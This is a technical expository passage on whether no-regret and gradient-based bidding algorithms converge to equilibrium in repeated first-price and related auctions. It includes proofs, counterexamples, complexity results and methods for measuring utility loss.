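α(k) = (v − k) · P(k)/2,

α(k + 1) = (v − k − 1) · (P(k) + P(k + 1)/2),

and the difference is

α(k + 1) − α(k) = (v − k − 2)/2 · P(k) + (v − k − 1)/2 · P(k + 1).

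For k = 0 this is positive, because a bidder who bids 1 instead of 0 pays 1 more but wins outright where it used to tie. Both bidders therefore stop bidding 0. Then 1 is the lowest bid, and the same reasoning eliminates it and each higher bid up to v − 3. (If the rival has used neither k nor k + 1, then k never wins, and v − 1 has the better record.) At k = v − 2 the first term is zero. A bidder whose rival always bids v − 2 gains nothing by raising its bid to v − 1, so with two equal bidders the process can stop at either v − 2 or v − 1.

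The proof has to account for the discarded bids that randomised learners still occasionally make, and for the early rounds in their records, when low bids were common. Deng and colleagues divide time into stages long enough for the early rounds to stop mattering, then bound the effect of the random bids. Each stage ends at least 8NV times as late as the one before, where N is the number of bidders. With two bidders and values of 10, removing each bid level multiplies the elapsed time by at least 160. Learners may be far quicker in practice, but the true rate is unknown.

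### If play converges, the price is right

Kolumbus and Nisan studied two bidders with values v ≥ w who both use mean-based no-regret algorithms and bid in multiples of a small step ε. They proved that if the long-run distribution of bid pairs converges, the average price approaches w, up to an error of order ε, and the higher-value bidder wins almost always when ε is small compared with v − w.

The limit must be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the proof uses the mean-based property to rule out the bad ones. Suppose a bidder keeps making a bid i, although another bid is never worse and sometimes better against the bids its rival uses. The average payoff of i then falls behind by a fixed margin, and a mean-based learner abandons it. This eliminates the four-bid example, in which both bidders rotate through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0.01 earns 0.99 and a bid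 of 0 earns 0.5 on average, while both lose against the other three bids. Mean-based learners would therefore drop 0, and the same argument would then apply to 0.46, the lowest remaining bid.

The argument for general values uses the lowest bid that each bidder still makes. If these two bids are equal and well below w, either bidder does better by bidding one step higher. If they differ, the lower one always loses and earns zero. That bidder would keep using it only if the alternatives also earned zero, but a bid near w would sometimes win at a profit. The higher-value bidder must therefore end up bidding between w − 2ε and w + ε.

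In the limit, this bidder loses with probability at most 2ε/(v − w + ε), where ε is the grid spacing. For values of $10 and $7, this bound is below 1% if bids are in cents but 50% if they are in whole dollars, so on a coarse grid the theorem constrains the price much more tightly than it constrains who wins.

In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations of first-price auctions, multiplicative-weights bidders with values 1 and 0.5 reached the second-price outcome. Bidders with equal values also reached it, but more slowly than in almost any other simulation. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that, for multiplicative weights, this result holds without assuming that play converges. The result is specific to first-price auctions, since the same learners can pay well below the second-highest value under second-price rules.

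### The number of bidders with the highest value

Deng and colleagues dropped the assumption that play converges and found that whether mean-based bidders reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how many of them share the highest value.

| Bidders with the highest value | Share of rounds in equilibrium | Their current bid probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Approaches 1 | Settle on v₁ − 1 |
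| Two | Approaches 1, with both at v₁ − 1 or both at v₁ − 2 | May never settle |
| One | May stay below 1 | May never settle |

The positive results hold with probability one for every mean-based algorithm. When two bidders share the highest value, v₁, the equilibrium reached can vary between algorithms and between runs of the same algorithm. Adding a third bidder with value v₁ − 1 eliminates the lower equilibrium.

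Fictitious play between two bidders with value 3 shows how this happens. If both first bid 0, the best reply is 1, which earns 2, and both switch to it. After t rounds, a bid of 1 would have earned an average of 1 + 1/t and a bid of 2 an average of exactly 1, so they bid 1 forever. If both had started with 2, they would have stayed there, since every lower bid loses. Other mean-based learners may not settle on 1, because its lead of 1/t shrinks to zero and the mean-based condition does not limit how often a learner makes a bid that is only slightly behind. Deng and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this condition and bids 2 with certainty in infinitely many rounds, although those rounds make up a vanishing share of the total.

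With a single top bidder, they give a counterexample with values 10, 7 and 7. All three bidders follow the leader, and their bids repeat the cycle

(7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6), (7, 1, 1).

Bidder 1 keeps bidding 7 because it earns 3, while the best alternatives, 2 and 6, would each have earned about 2.67. The other two bidders always lose. All of their bids have a record of zero, so the rule for choosing among equally good bids determines what they bid. In every third round, they both bid 1. The bids in that round are not an equilibrium, because bidder 1 could have won by bidding 2 instead of 7.

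The seller still gets the second-price outcome in this counterexample, since bidder 1 wins every round and pays 7. The counterexample shows that losing bidders may have no reason to settle on a bid, which is a much smaller problem than a low price. In experiments with multiplicative weights and ε-greedy, current play also failed to converge to an equilibrium in some cases with one top bidder. Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela showed in 1998 that fictitious play may or may not find a Nash equilibrium in this kind of auction.

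The idea of dividing time into stages came from *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020). Its first-price theorem concerns a different case, in which two mean-based bidders draw new uniform values in every round. The theorem also requires an initial phase in which both bid uniformly at random, whatever their values. This phase leads learners toward equilibrium because the best reply to a uniform random bid on [0,1] is half one's value, which is also the equilibrium bid. Afterwards, each learner bids within one grid step of half its value with high probability.

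With ten bid levels, their formula gives no useful guarantee until the random exploration phase has lasted more than a billion rounds, although their simulated bidders converged much faster than the theory predicts. Deng and colleagues' theorem requires no exploration phase, but it applies only when bidders' values are fixed.

### Gradient ascent with one or two top bidders

None of these results guarantees the seller a good price when one bidder has the highest value and play might not converge. Ahunbay and colleagues proved such a guarantee in June 2026 for bidders that use online gradient ascent. Each bidder keeps a list x of probabilities, one for each bid, and updates it by

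x(t + 1) = Π[x(t) + ηₜ g(t)],

where g(t) lists the expected payoff of each bid against the rivals' current probabilities, and ηₜ is a step size that might shrink like 1/√t. The added payoffs usually make the numbers sum to more than 1, so the projection Π replaces them with the closest valid list of probabilities.

Only the two bidders with the highest values have to learn this way. The others can bid anything below their values. In the long run, average welfare is at least v₁ − 2 and average revenue at least v₂ − 2. If v₁ exceeds v₂ by two or more, welfare approaches v₁ and revenue approaches v₂.

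With values 10 and 7, the stronger bidder therefore bids 7 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Average revenue tends to 7, the stronger bidder's average profit to 3, and average welfare to 10. Adding a third bidder with value 7 that bids erratically would not change these results. When two bidders both have value 10, the theorem guarantees the seller only 8. No higher guarantee is possible, because both bidders bidding 8 is an equilibrium.

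The argument that rules out low bids for mean-based learners does not work for gradient ascent. A mean-based learner keeps a running record of how badly a bid has performed. Under gradient ascent, a bid's probability cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, further bad results are not recorded, and the bid can return soon after conditions change. Gradient ascent is not even guaranteed to stop using a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the rivals do.

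Ahunbay and colleagues use potential functions instead. Suppose we want to show that bidder 1 eventually stops bidding ℓ. We look for a bounded function h of the top two bidders' probabilities that rises in every round by at least ηₜ times bidder 1's current probability of bidding ℓ, apart from a small error of order ηₜ². Since h is bounded, it cannot keep rising, so the bidder cannot keep bidding ℓ. With a constant step size η over T rounds,

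average probability of bidding ℓ ≤ C · (1/(ηT) + η)

for some constant C. Choosing η = 1/√T makes the right-hand side shrink like 1/√T. The function must also satisfy a condition at the edges of the set of probabilities, so that the projection cannot undo the rise.

Finding h is the hard part, because the obvious candidates can move in the wrong direction. The expected second-highest bid can fall instead of rising steadily towards v₂. With values 5 and 3, for example, one gradient step lowers it from 0.14 to 0.1393. The total amount that bidders could gain by deviating can also increase.

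Earlier work by Ahunbay and Bichler used quadratic potentials. Each of the most useful ones corresponds to a change of strategy that takes the probability on some set of bids and spreads it evenly over all the other bids. The potential rises if the change would be profitable. These potentials are enough to prove convergence when at least three bidders share the highest value, but not when only one or two do.

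A tie shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose two bidders both bid 0 and one of them has value 7. It earns 7/2 = 3.5 on average. Spreading its bid evenly over 1 to 6 would earn

(6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/6 = 3.5,

so the change gains nothing and the potential does not rise. In a three-way tie the bidder would earn only 7/3, and the same change would be profitable. With two bidders, the change has to favour a bid of 1, which earns 6, over a bid of 6, which earns 1. Cubic potentials allow this. The extra weight on the next bid up can be at most proportional to the probability the bidder still puts on the low bids, so the gain is small, but it is positive and that is all the proof needs.

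After removing 0 from bidder 1's bids, the proof uses a new potential to remove 1, and continues one bid at a time up to v₂ − 3. A later potential may fall while lower bids still have some probability, so the proof adds all the potentials together and gives the earlier ones enough weight to compensate. These weights make the constant C exponential in v₂, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of the waiting time, unlike the explicit bound that Ipsen and Skoulakis proved for no-swap-regret bidders. Ahunbay and colleagues suspect that a better choice of weights would give a polynomial bound.

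The theorem also doesn't establish whether current bids settle. Last-iterate convergence of gradient ascent in this model has been proved only when at least three bidders share the highest value. Another strong assumption is that gradients are exact. A real bidder may see only its rivals' actual bids, or just whether it won, and would have to estimate expected payoffs from these samples. The theorem doesn't cover random values either. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener, 2026) does, but only when all bidders share one strategy.

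### An auction where learning is easier

Much of the difficulty comes from the winner-take-all rule, under which a tiny change in a bid can decide who gets the item. A proportional-allocation (Kelly) auction instead divides a resource, such as bandwidth, among the bidders. Bidder i bids bᵢ, receives the share bᵢ/(b₁ + … + bₙ), and pays bᵢ.

Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study bidders whose value is logarithmic in their share. They derive this from a wireless network in which service providers bid for bandwidth and then divide it fairly among their users. Apart from terms that do not depend on the bids, a provider with N users has the payoff

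N · ln(share) − bid.

With two providers, N = 10 and a rival bid of s, the derivative of this payoff is zero when b(b + s) = 10s. In equilibrium, both bid 5. If both start at 4, their best replies are about 4.63 and then 4.87, so the distance from equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.37 to 0.13. In a first-price auction with values 10 and 7, best replies may not converge. Once the stronger bidder bids 7, the weaker one can earn at most zero, so a bid of 0 is among its best replies. If it bids 0, the stronger bidder's best reply drops to 1 and the bids start climbing again.

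Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that the Kelly auction with logarithmic values has exactly one Nash equilibrium when each bidder has a positive minimum bid and a budget. The bids in each round converge to this equilibrium if all bidders use gradient steps, if all use dual averaging (a related method that adds up past gradients), or if all best-respond to the previous round's bids. Bidders can use different learning rates. The proof for gradient steps relies on payoff gradients being monotone, which they are not in standard models of the first-price auction.

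In the simulations, best replies converged fastest and earned the bidders the most on average, followed by gradient steps and then dual averaging. When some bidders used one method and the rest another, play sometimes failed to converge to the equilibrium, though the bidders' average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium values.

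## Convergence when values are private and random

A bidder whose value never changes has to learn only one bid, but a bidder whose value changes from round to round has to learn a function β that gives a bid for every value it might have. For fixed values, Ahunbay and colleagues proved, by eliminating low bids one at a time, that gradient ascent comes close to the second-price outcome. That approach is harder with random values, because a bid that is too low for a value of 0.9 may be right for a value of 0.3.

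The bids for different values also affect one another. Take the uniform example with two bidders under first-price rules, and suppose the rival uses an increasing function β. A bid of b beats every rival value below β⁻¹(b), so a bidder with value v expects to earn (v − b) · β⁻¹(b). If this bidder currently uses β too, the derivative of its payoff with respect to its bid is

g(v) = (v − β(v))/β′(v) − v.

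The last term is the cost of raising the bid, since the bidder pays the increase whenever it wins, which happens with probability v. The first term is the benefit. Each extra win is worth v − β(v), and a small increase in the bid overtakes more rival values where β is flat than where it is steep. Whether a bidder should raise or lower its bid therefore depends on what bidders with slightly different values bid. At the equilibrium β\*(v) = v/2, the two terms cancel for every v.

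### Two conditions that would guarantee convergence

Suppose all bidders use the same function β and update it in the same way, and write g[β] for the gradient at β. The equilibrium condition then takes the form of a variational inequality:

∫ g[β\*](v) · (β(v) − β\*(v)) dF(v) ≤ 0 for every allowed β,

where F is the distribution of values. In words, a bidder that starts from β\* and moves slightly towards any other function does not raise its average payoff. In some games a large move could still pay, so a solution need not be an equilibrium. For the first-price auction, however, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, prove that the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only solution among bid functions whose slope stays above some positive minimum. A gradient learner that settles on such a function has therefore found the equilibrium, but the result does not show that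 it will settle.

Monotonicity, which we met earlier as a common basis for convergence proofs, now has an exact form. The gradient is monotone if, for any two bid functions β and γ,

∫ (g[γ](v) − g[β](v)) · (γ(v) − β(v)) dF(v) ≤ 0.

With a single decision-maker, this would mean that the payoff is concave. The Minty condition asks for less. It requires a function β\* such that

∫ g[β](v) · (β(v) − β\*(v)) dF(v) ≤ 0 for every allowed β.

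The variational inequality evaluates the gradient only at β\*, while the Minty condition evaluates it everywhere else. If the condition holds, the gradient never points away from β\*, wherever the learners currently are. A monotone gradient always satisfies it, because

∫ g[β] · (β − β\*) dF ≤ ∫ g[β\*] · (β − β\*) dF ≤ 0.

The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses the variational inequality. Under the Minty condition, some algorithms that compute a trial update before each actual update are guaranteed to converge.

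### The second-price auction meets one condition

In a second-price auction the winner does not pay its own bid, so the cost term disappears and the gradient in the uniform example is

g(v) = (v − β(v))/β′(v).

It is positive for every value that bids too little and negative for every value that bids too much. With truthful bidding as β\*, the Minty integral is

−∫ (v − β(v))²/β′(v) dv,

which is never positive. *Beyond Monotonicity* extends this to any number of bidders who draw their values independently from the same distribution.

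In the earlier example, a bidder with value 0.8 could not learn to prefer bidding 0.8 to bidding 0.4 because the rival always bid 0.3. Here the rival's bids are spread over a range, so a small change in a bid sometimes decides who wins. The assumption that everybody uses the same increasing function also rules out the equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0.

The Minty condition guarantees that the optimistic dual extrapolation algorithm converges, with error of order 1/√K after K iterations. Each iteration involves solving further variational inequalities, so the algorithm is suited to researchers with a solver and is unlikely to describe how live bidders behave.

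The gradient of the second-price auction is still not monotone. *Beyond Monotonicity* gives a counterexample that compares the function 0.61v with a function made of three linear pieces, where the middle piece has a slope of 0.09. Dividing by this slope makes the gradient on that piece about eleven times larger, which is enough to give the monotonicity integral the wrong sign.

### The first-price auction meets neither

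Flat stretches cause more trouble under first-price rules. Suppose both bidders in the uniform example use

β(v) = 0.8v for v up to 1/2, and β(v) = 0.3 + 0.2v above 1/2.

For values v between 0 and 1, these bids are all higher than the equilibrium bid v/2, so they should fall. They do fall when v is below 1/2, where the gradient is −0.75v. When v is above 1/2, the gradient is 3v − 1.5, which is positive, so bids that are already too high rise further.

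For example, a bidder with value 0.75 bids 0.45 when its equilibrium bid is 0.375. Because the rival's bidding function has a slope of 0.2 there, raising the bid by 0.01 wins another 5% of rounds. Each of those wins is worth about 0.30, which adds 0.015 to the bidder's average profit per round. The bidder also pays 0.01 more in the 75% of rounds it was already winning, which costs an average of 0.0075 per round. Raising the bid against this rival is therefore profitable, even though it moves the pair further from equilibrium.

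Low values contribute −3/320 to the Minty integral and high values contribute 6/320, so the total is positive and the condition fails. Starting near the equilibrium does not avoid this failure. If we squeeze the steep and flat pieces into a narrow band at the top of the range and bid v/2 below it, the resulting function still violates the condition and can be as close to the equilibrium as we like. The first-price gradient is therefore not monotone, because a monotone gradient would satisfy the Minty condition.

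Neither of these standard conditions for convergence held, so they could not explain why neural networks and other gradient learners had been finding equilibria in a wide range of simulated auctions for several years. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so learning can converge without them.

### Learning one slope

The simplest learner that we can follow by hand bids a fixed multiple of its value. Suppose one bidder bids a times its value and its rival bids b times its own, with a no larger than b. The first bidder wins with probability av/b when its value is v, so its average payoff is

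∫ (v − av) · (av/b) dv = a(1 − a)/(3b).

The derivative with respect to a is (1 − 2a)/(3b). If both bidders currently use the same multiple b, each sees the gradient

(1 − 2b)/(3b).

The gradient is positive when b is below 1/2 and negative when b is above it. If b starts at 0.9 and the step size is 0.5, the gradient is −0.8/2.7 ≈ −0.296, so the first step lowers b by 0.148 to 0.752.

| Step | Multiple b | Gradient |
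|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.296 |
| 1 | 0.752 | −0.223 |
| 2 | 0.640 | −0.146 |
| 3 | 0.567 | −0.079 |
| 4 | 0.528 | −0.035 |
| 5 | 0.510 | −0.013 |
| 6 | 0.504 | |

Close to the equilibrium, each step removes about two thirds of the remaining distance. With a step size above 1.5, b would overshoot and land farther from 1/2 than it started, so it would not settle there.

When there is only one number to learn, the gradient can only point towards the equilibrium or away from it, and here it always points towards it. The counterexample depends on having two slopes to learn.

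### Two slopes and a Lyapunov function

Let b₁ be the slope of the bid function for values below 1/2 and b₂ its slope above 1/2. The equilibrium is b₁ = b₂ = 1/2, and the gradient has two components:

for b₁: (3 − 2b₁)/(16b₂) + 1/(24b₁) − 1/3,

for b₂: (5 − 3b₁ − 7b₂)/(48b₂).

The counterexample is the point b₁ = 0.8, b₂ = 0.2, where the gradient's components are about 0.156 and 0.125. There b₂ moves towards 1/2, but b₁ moves away from it, because a larger b₁ also raises the bids for values above 1/2, where bidding more increases the expected payoff. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows at first. If we follow the gradient in small steps, b₁ rises to just under 0.87 before it starts to fall, when b₂ is about 0.28.

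Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, plotted these paths and saw all of them end at the equilibrium, including those that crossed the region where the Minty condition fails. Proving it requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path. The ordinary squared distance does not qualify, since it rises at (0.8, 0.2). Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, a longer version of the 2025 paper, found that a weighted distance works:

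h(b₁, b₂) = 10(b₁ − 1/2)² + 26(b₂ − 1/2)².

At (0.8, 0.2), the growing error in b₁ adds 20 · 0.3 · 0.156 ≈ 0.94 to the rate of change of h, and the shrinking error in b₂ subtracts 52 · 0.3 · 0.125 = 1.95. The net rate is about −1.01, so h falls while the unweighted distance rises.

They found the weights by requiring h to fall at each point of a grid and solving for suitable coefficients by linear programming. To cover the points in between, the proof multiplies the rate of change of h by b₁b₂, which gives a polynomial, and rewrites it as a sum of three products. In each product, one factor is non-negative because of a limit on the slopes, and the other is a quadratic that is negative except at the equilibrium. Finally, the proof shows that h still falls when a path runs along the edge of the allowed set, where the projection changes the path's direction.

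The theorem covers two bidders with uniform values who share one bid function made of two linear pieces. Both slopes must stay above a positive minimum, and the bidders follow exact gradients in continuous time. Under these conditions, they converge to the equilibrium from every starting point. In their abstract, Bichler and colleagues describe the result as a convergence proof for first- and second-price auctions that uses a Lyapunov function for piecewise linear bid functions, but they don't mention that the proof covers only two pieces.

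For three and four pieces, a computer search over polynomials gave numerical evidence that a Lyapunov function exists. In gradient ascent runs with up to sixteen pieces, from 100 random starting points for each number of pieces, the average distance to the equilibrium kept falling, though slowly when there were many pieces.

### Any increasing bid function

A proof from November 2026 makes the restriction to two pieces unnecessary. In their work on Möbius pricing games, Bichler and colleagues track the largest error at any value instead of an average over all values. In the uniform example with two bidders, let y(v) = β(v) − v/2 be the error in the bid for value v. Substituting this into the gradient gives

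rate of change of y(v) = −(y(v) + v · y′(v))/β′(v).

At a smooth peak of the error, y′ is zero and only −y/β′ remains, so the largest error shrinks. The y′ term moves errors towards higher values of v. In the counterexample, the error is largest at v = 1/2, where it equals 0.15, and declines to zero at v = 1. The gradient moves this peak to the right, which raises the errors at v > 1/2 even as the peak shrinks, so an average distance can grow on the way to equilibrium.

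Most of the proof deals with functions for which this equation breaks down. A smooth bid function can develop a kink after a finite time, and a flat one makes the gradient infinite or undefined. Bichler and colleagues use a generalised notion of solution that allows both. The current bids converge to the equilibrium from any continuous starting function that never decreases and never bids above value, even one that bids zero for every value. The theorem holds for any number of bidders whose values are drawn independently from one distribution with a continuous, positive density. It also covers pay-as-bid auctions for several identical items and some forms of price competition between firms, but not all-pay auctions or risk-averse bidders.

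Convergence slows sharply as the number of bidders grows. With two bidders, the largest error shrinks exponentially. With n ≥ 3 bidders, it is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of order t^(−1/(n−2)) in time t, which is the best possible rate. For uniform values and a version of the algorithm that runs on a grid, every bid is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of equilibrium after about 545 rounds with two bidders, about 1.5 million with three, and about 3 trillion with five.

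Learning is slowest at low values. Among ten bidders with values drawn uniformly from [0, 1], one with a value of 0.2 wins about once in two million rounds if they all use the same increasing function, so its payoff barely depends on its bid and its gradient is tiny. For the same reason, the errors that last longest barely reduce the bidders' payoffs.

The theorem also allows noisy gradients. If the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the bids on a sufficiently fine fixed grid converge with probability one to a point close to the equilibrium. However, the theorem assumes that all bidders share one bid function and update it with the same estimate for each value in each round. This suits self-play, but companies that start from different bids, choose different learning rates or see different samples will soon have different bid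 functions, so the proof does not apply to them. Nobody has shown whether small differences between bid functions die out or grow.

### What a grid of bids changes

Most learning programs choose from a finite set of bids, which changes the game. In the uniform example, a bidder with value 0.3 should bid 0.15, but cannot if bids must be multiples of 0.1. When values are also discrete, there may be no equilibrium in which each bidder always makes the same bid for a given value.

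Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability, bid in multiples of 0.1, and share ties evenly. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. A bidder with value 1 wants to bid one step above what its rival bids at value 1, so these bids rise. Once the rival's bid reaches 0.5, outbidding it earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Bidding 0.1 instead wins only when the rival has value 0, but it earns more, ½ · 0.9 = 0.45. The rival can then drop to 0.2, and the bids start rising again. The only equilibria are mixed, so a bidder with value 1 must randomise.

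A learner on a grid therefore needs a probability for each bid at each value. Expected payoffs are linear in those probabilities. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, use this linearity to show that if their learners converge to a strategy with a single bid for each value, that strategy is an equilibrium of the discretised auction. For single-item auctions, they also show that such an equilibrium approximates one of the original auction with continuous values and bids, if the original has one. Monotonicity fails both on the grid and with continuous bids, so the grid is not the cause.

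### Gradient learners with separate strategies

Bürgermeister and colleagues study bidders on a grid who may each have a different strategy. They ask which joint distributions of bids can persist on average, rather than trying to show that current bids converge. Low external regret alone allows too many of these distributions, for instance when values have the distribution F(v) = v². Their October 2026 paper uses the fact that projected gradient ascent rules out more deviations than low external regret does.

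A deviation in their definition is a table d(a′, a) that gives the rate at which a bidder shifts probability to the bid a′ when its recommended bid is a. Each allowed deviation has the form

d(a′, a) = Q(a′, a) + q(a′),

where Q is symmetric, so that Q(a′, a) = Q(a, a′). For each a, the entries must add up to zero, which means that probability only moves between bids, and d(a′, a) must be at least zero whenever a′ differs from a. A joint distribution of values and bids is a Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium if, for every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every allowed deviation d,

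E[ Σ d(a′, aᵢ) · uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) | vᵢ ] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all bids a′. The values must also follow their true distribution, and a bidder's recommended bid must not reveal anything about its rivals' values.

Switching to one fixed bid is an allowed deviation, so every semicoarse equilibrium is also a coarse one. Exchanging 0.3 and 0.4 at equal rates is also allowed. If there are at least three bids, however, replacing 0.3 with 0.4 and leaving all other bids alone is not allowed, because the symmetry of Q requires some flow in the other direction. Swap regret covers such one-way replacements, so the set of semicoarse equilibria can be larger than the set of correlated equilibria.

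Symmetry is what connects these deviations to gradient ascent. Let x be the list of a bidder's bid probabilities at some value, and consider

h(x) = ½ xᵀQx + qᵀx.

When Q is symmetric, the gradient of h is Qx + q, the direction in which the deviation would shift the probabilities. So h is a quadratic potential like those for fixed values. It rises whenever the deviation would be profitable, which rules out lasting gains from deviating. The other two requirements on d prevent the projection from cancelling this rise. When Q is not symmetric, the argument fails because Qx + q is not the gradient of any function.

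The average play of projected gradient ascent therefore approaches the set of semicoarse equilibria if step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/√t. Bidders can have different starting points and strategies.

The smaller the set, the more precisely this determines the bids. Bürgermeister and colleagues measured its size numerically for two bidders. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into ξ equal steps and used linear programming to find the semicoarse equilibrium furthest from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. For F(v) = v², the average squared difference between its bids and the Bayes-Nash bids was roughly 1/(10ξ). With 20 steps that is 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07 in a bid. The error shrank as they refined the grid, whereas the error for the worst coarse equilibrium does not.

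The grids had at most about 30 steps. At that size the linear program has roughly 180,000 variables and takes 11 minutes to solve, and finer grids also caused numerical problems. For uniform values, the measured distance rises and falls from one grid size to the next because the equilibrium bids, which are half of each bidder's value, fit some grids better than others. The result from a single grid size can therefore mislead, so the evidence is the trend across grid sizes.

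The trend is much weaker for distributions such as F(v) = v^α with a large α, which is highly convex and puts most values near 1. The semicoarse set then shrinks slowly, much more slowly than the set of correlated equilibria. Such an auction is close to one with fixed and equal values. When two bidders both have a value of exactly 1, every correlated equilibrium on the grid has them making the same bid, one of the three highest. The semicoarse set is far larger, but it may include outcomes that gradient learners never produce, so its size does not show that they fail.

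Like the theorem for fixed values, this result assumes exact gradients. Bürgermeister and colleagues expect learners with sampled gradients to behave the same way in the limit but have not proved it. They also have not proved that the set shrinks to the equilibrium, except for distributions where the coarse set already shrinks to it.

### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

These results depend largely on bidders being symmetric. When bidders differ, there is usually no formula for the equilibrium, and computational complexity limits what any learning rule could achieve.

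*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas et al., 2021) studies auctions with continuous values, a finite set of bids and ties broken uniformly at random. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so probably intractable in the worst case. Finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as computing exact fixed points for a broad class of functions. The hardness proof needs subjective beliefs, meaning that two bidders may disagree about how a third bidder's values are distributed. The paper leaves open whether the problem is still hard when all bidders hold the same beliefs.

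When values are discrete, an equilibrium with one definite bid per value may again not exist. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. According to *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025), the 2024 paper's hardness results also apply only to subjective beliefs.

When bidders share common beliefs, the difficulty of approximating an equilibrium depends on how ties are broken. According to Bichler and colleagues' summary of Chen and Peng's *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (2023), an even draw among tied bidders allows a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed accuracy, its running time grows polynomially with the size of the auction, but it may grow very quickly as the required accuracy increases. Under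 other tie-breaking rules, the approximation problem is PPAD-complete. The rule matters because ties are common when bids are restricted to a grid, and bidders will change their bids to win or avoid them.

If a learning rule quickly reached an approximate equilibrium in every auction with subjective beliefs, or under every tie-breaking rule, simulating it would solve a PPAD-complete problem efficiently. We should therefore not expect a theorem that guarantees fast convergence at that level of generality. These hardness results do not rule out slow convergence, or fast convergence in particular auctions such as the symmetric ones above.

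Subjective beliefs are also a poor model of bidders who learn from experience. Whatever these bidders believed at the start, they respond to their rivals' actual bids, which come from one real distribution of values. Chen and Peng's setting is closer to that of learning bidders, but the approximation scheme is not evidence that such bidders will converge, because it is a central computation that starts from a full description of the auction, which no single bidder has.

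## Approximate equilibrium and the evidence from simulated auctions

Most auctions that people want to analyse fall outside the theorems above, because the bidders differ, several items are for sale or the bidding has more than one stage. Researchers can still train bidders against each other in such an auction and then measure how far the result is from an equilibrium. They need this measurement because bids can stop changing while some bidder could still do much better by bidding differently.

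### What a small utility loss means

Write uᵢ(β) for bidder i's expected payoff when the bidders use the strategies β. Bidder i's utility loss is

ℓᵢ(β) = max over β′ᵢ of uᵢ(β′ᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(βᵢ, β₋ᵢ),

which is the most it could gain by changing strategy while its rivals keep theirs. If no bidder's loss exceeds ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium. Every set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium for some ε, so the term tells us little without the number.

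In the uniform first-price example, with a rival who bids half its value, a bidder with value x who bids b, up to 1/2, expects

2b(x − b) = x²/2 − 2(b − x/2)².

Missing the best bid by e therefore lowers the expected payoff by 2e², so small errors have little effect. Averaged over all values, the best response earns 0.1667. Bidding 0.55x earns 0.1630, about 2% less, and doubling the error by bidding 0.6x earns 0.1537, about 8% less.

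The same formula shows why a small loss does not guarantee that bids are close to equilibrium. A loss of 0.0001 allows an error of about 0.007 in every bid. Suppose both bidders bid 0.55x. Each could gain only 0.0015 by deviating, or 1% of what its best response would earn. Most researchers would accept this as an approximate equilibrium, but the seller's revenue is 10% higher than in the exact equilibrium.

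The utility loss also has to be compared with the profit a bidder can expect in equilibrium. With ten bidders and uniform values, that profit is only 1/110 each, or about 0.009. A bidder that always bids zero loses all of it, but this is still less than the 0.013 lost by bidding 0.6x against a single rival.

Researchers also define the loss in different ways. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, average it over a bidder's possible values, as we did above. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, take the largest loss at any value. For the bidder that bids 0.6x, the average loss is 0.013 and the largest is 0.1. The largest loss occurs at a value of 1, where the bidder bids 0.6 although 0.5 would have been certain to win.

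### Checking strategies after training

To check a trained strategy, a researcher freezes the rivals' strategies and looks for a better reply. In a single-round auction, the researcher can search directly by drawing many sets of rival values, computing the rivals' bids, and averaging the payoff of each bid on a grid. Repeating this for a range of the bidder's own values gives an approximate best response, and its extra payoff over the trained strategy estimates the utility loss. When there are too many situations to search, the researcher can instead train a new agent against the frozen rivals.

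A search for better replies gives only a lower bound on the true loss. If it finds a reply that earns 0.01 more, the loss is at least 0.01, apart from sampling error. If it finds nothing, the loss may still be large, because the search may have missed the best reply. Bosshard and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which the researcher allows only bids of zero. No permitted deviation helps, so the measured loss is exactly zero, even though anyone could win the real auction by bidding a penny. Pieroth and colleagues describe a game in which one player earns 1 by choosing exactly √2 and −1 by choosing anything else. A search over a grid of fractions would miss the best choice however fine the grid, because √2 is irrational.

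Sampling error tends to push the estimate upwards because the search picks whichever bid did best in the simulated auctions, and some of that success is luck. Pieroth and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a two-stage auction where everyone used the equilibrium strategy, so the true loss was zero. Their method greatly overestimated the loss with few simulations, but with many the estimate was slightly negative, because the equilibrium strategy did better than any strategy on the grid.

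### When an upper bound is available

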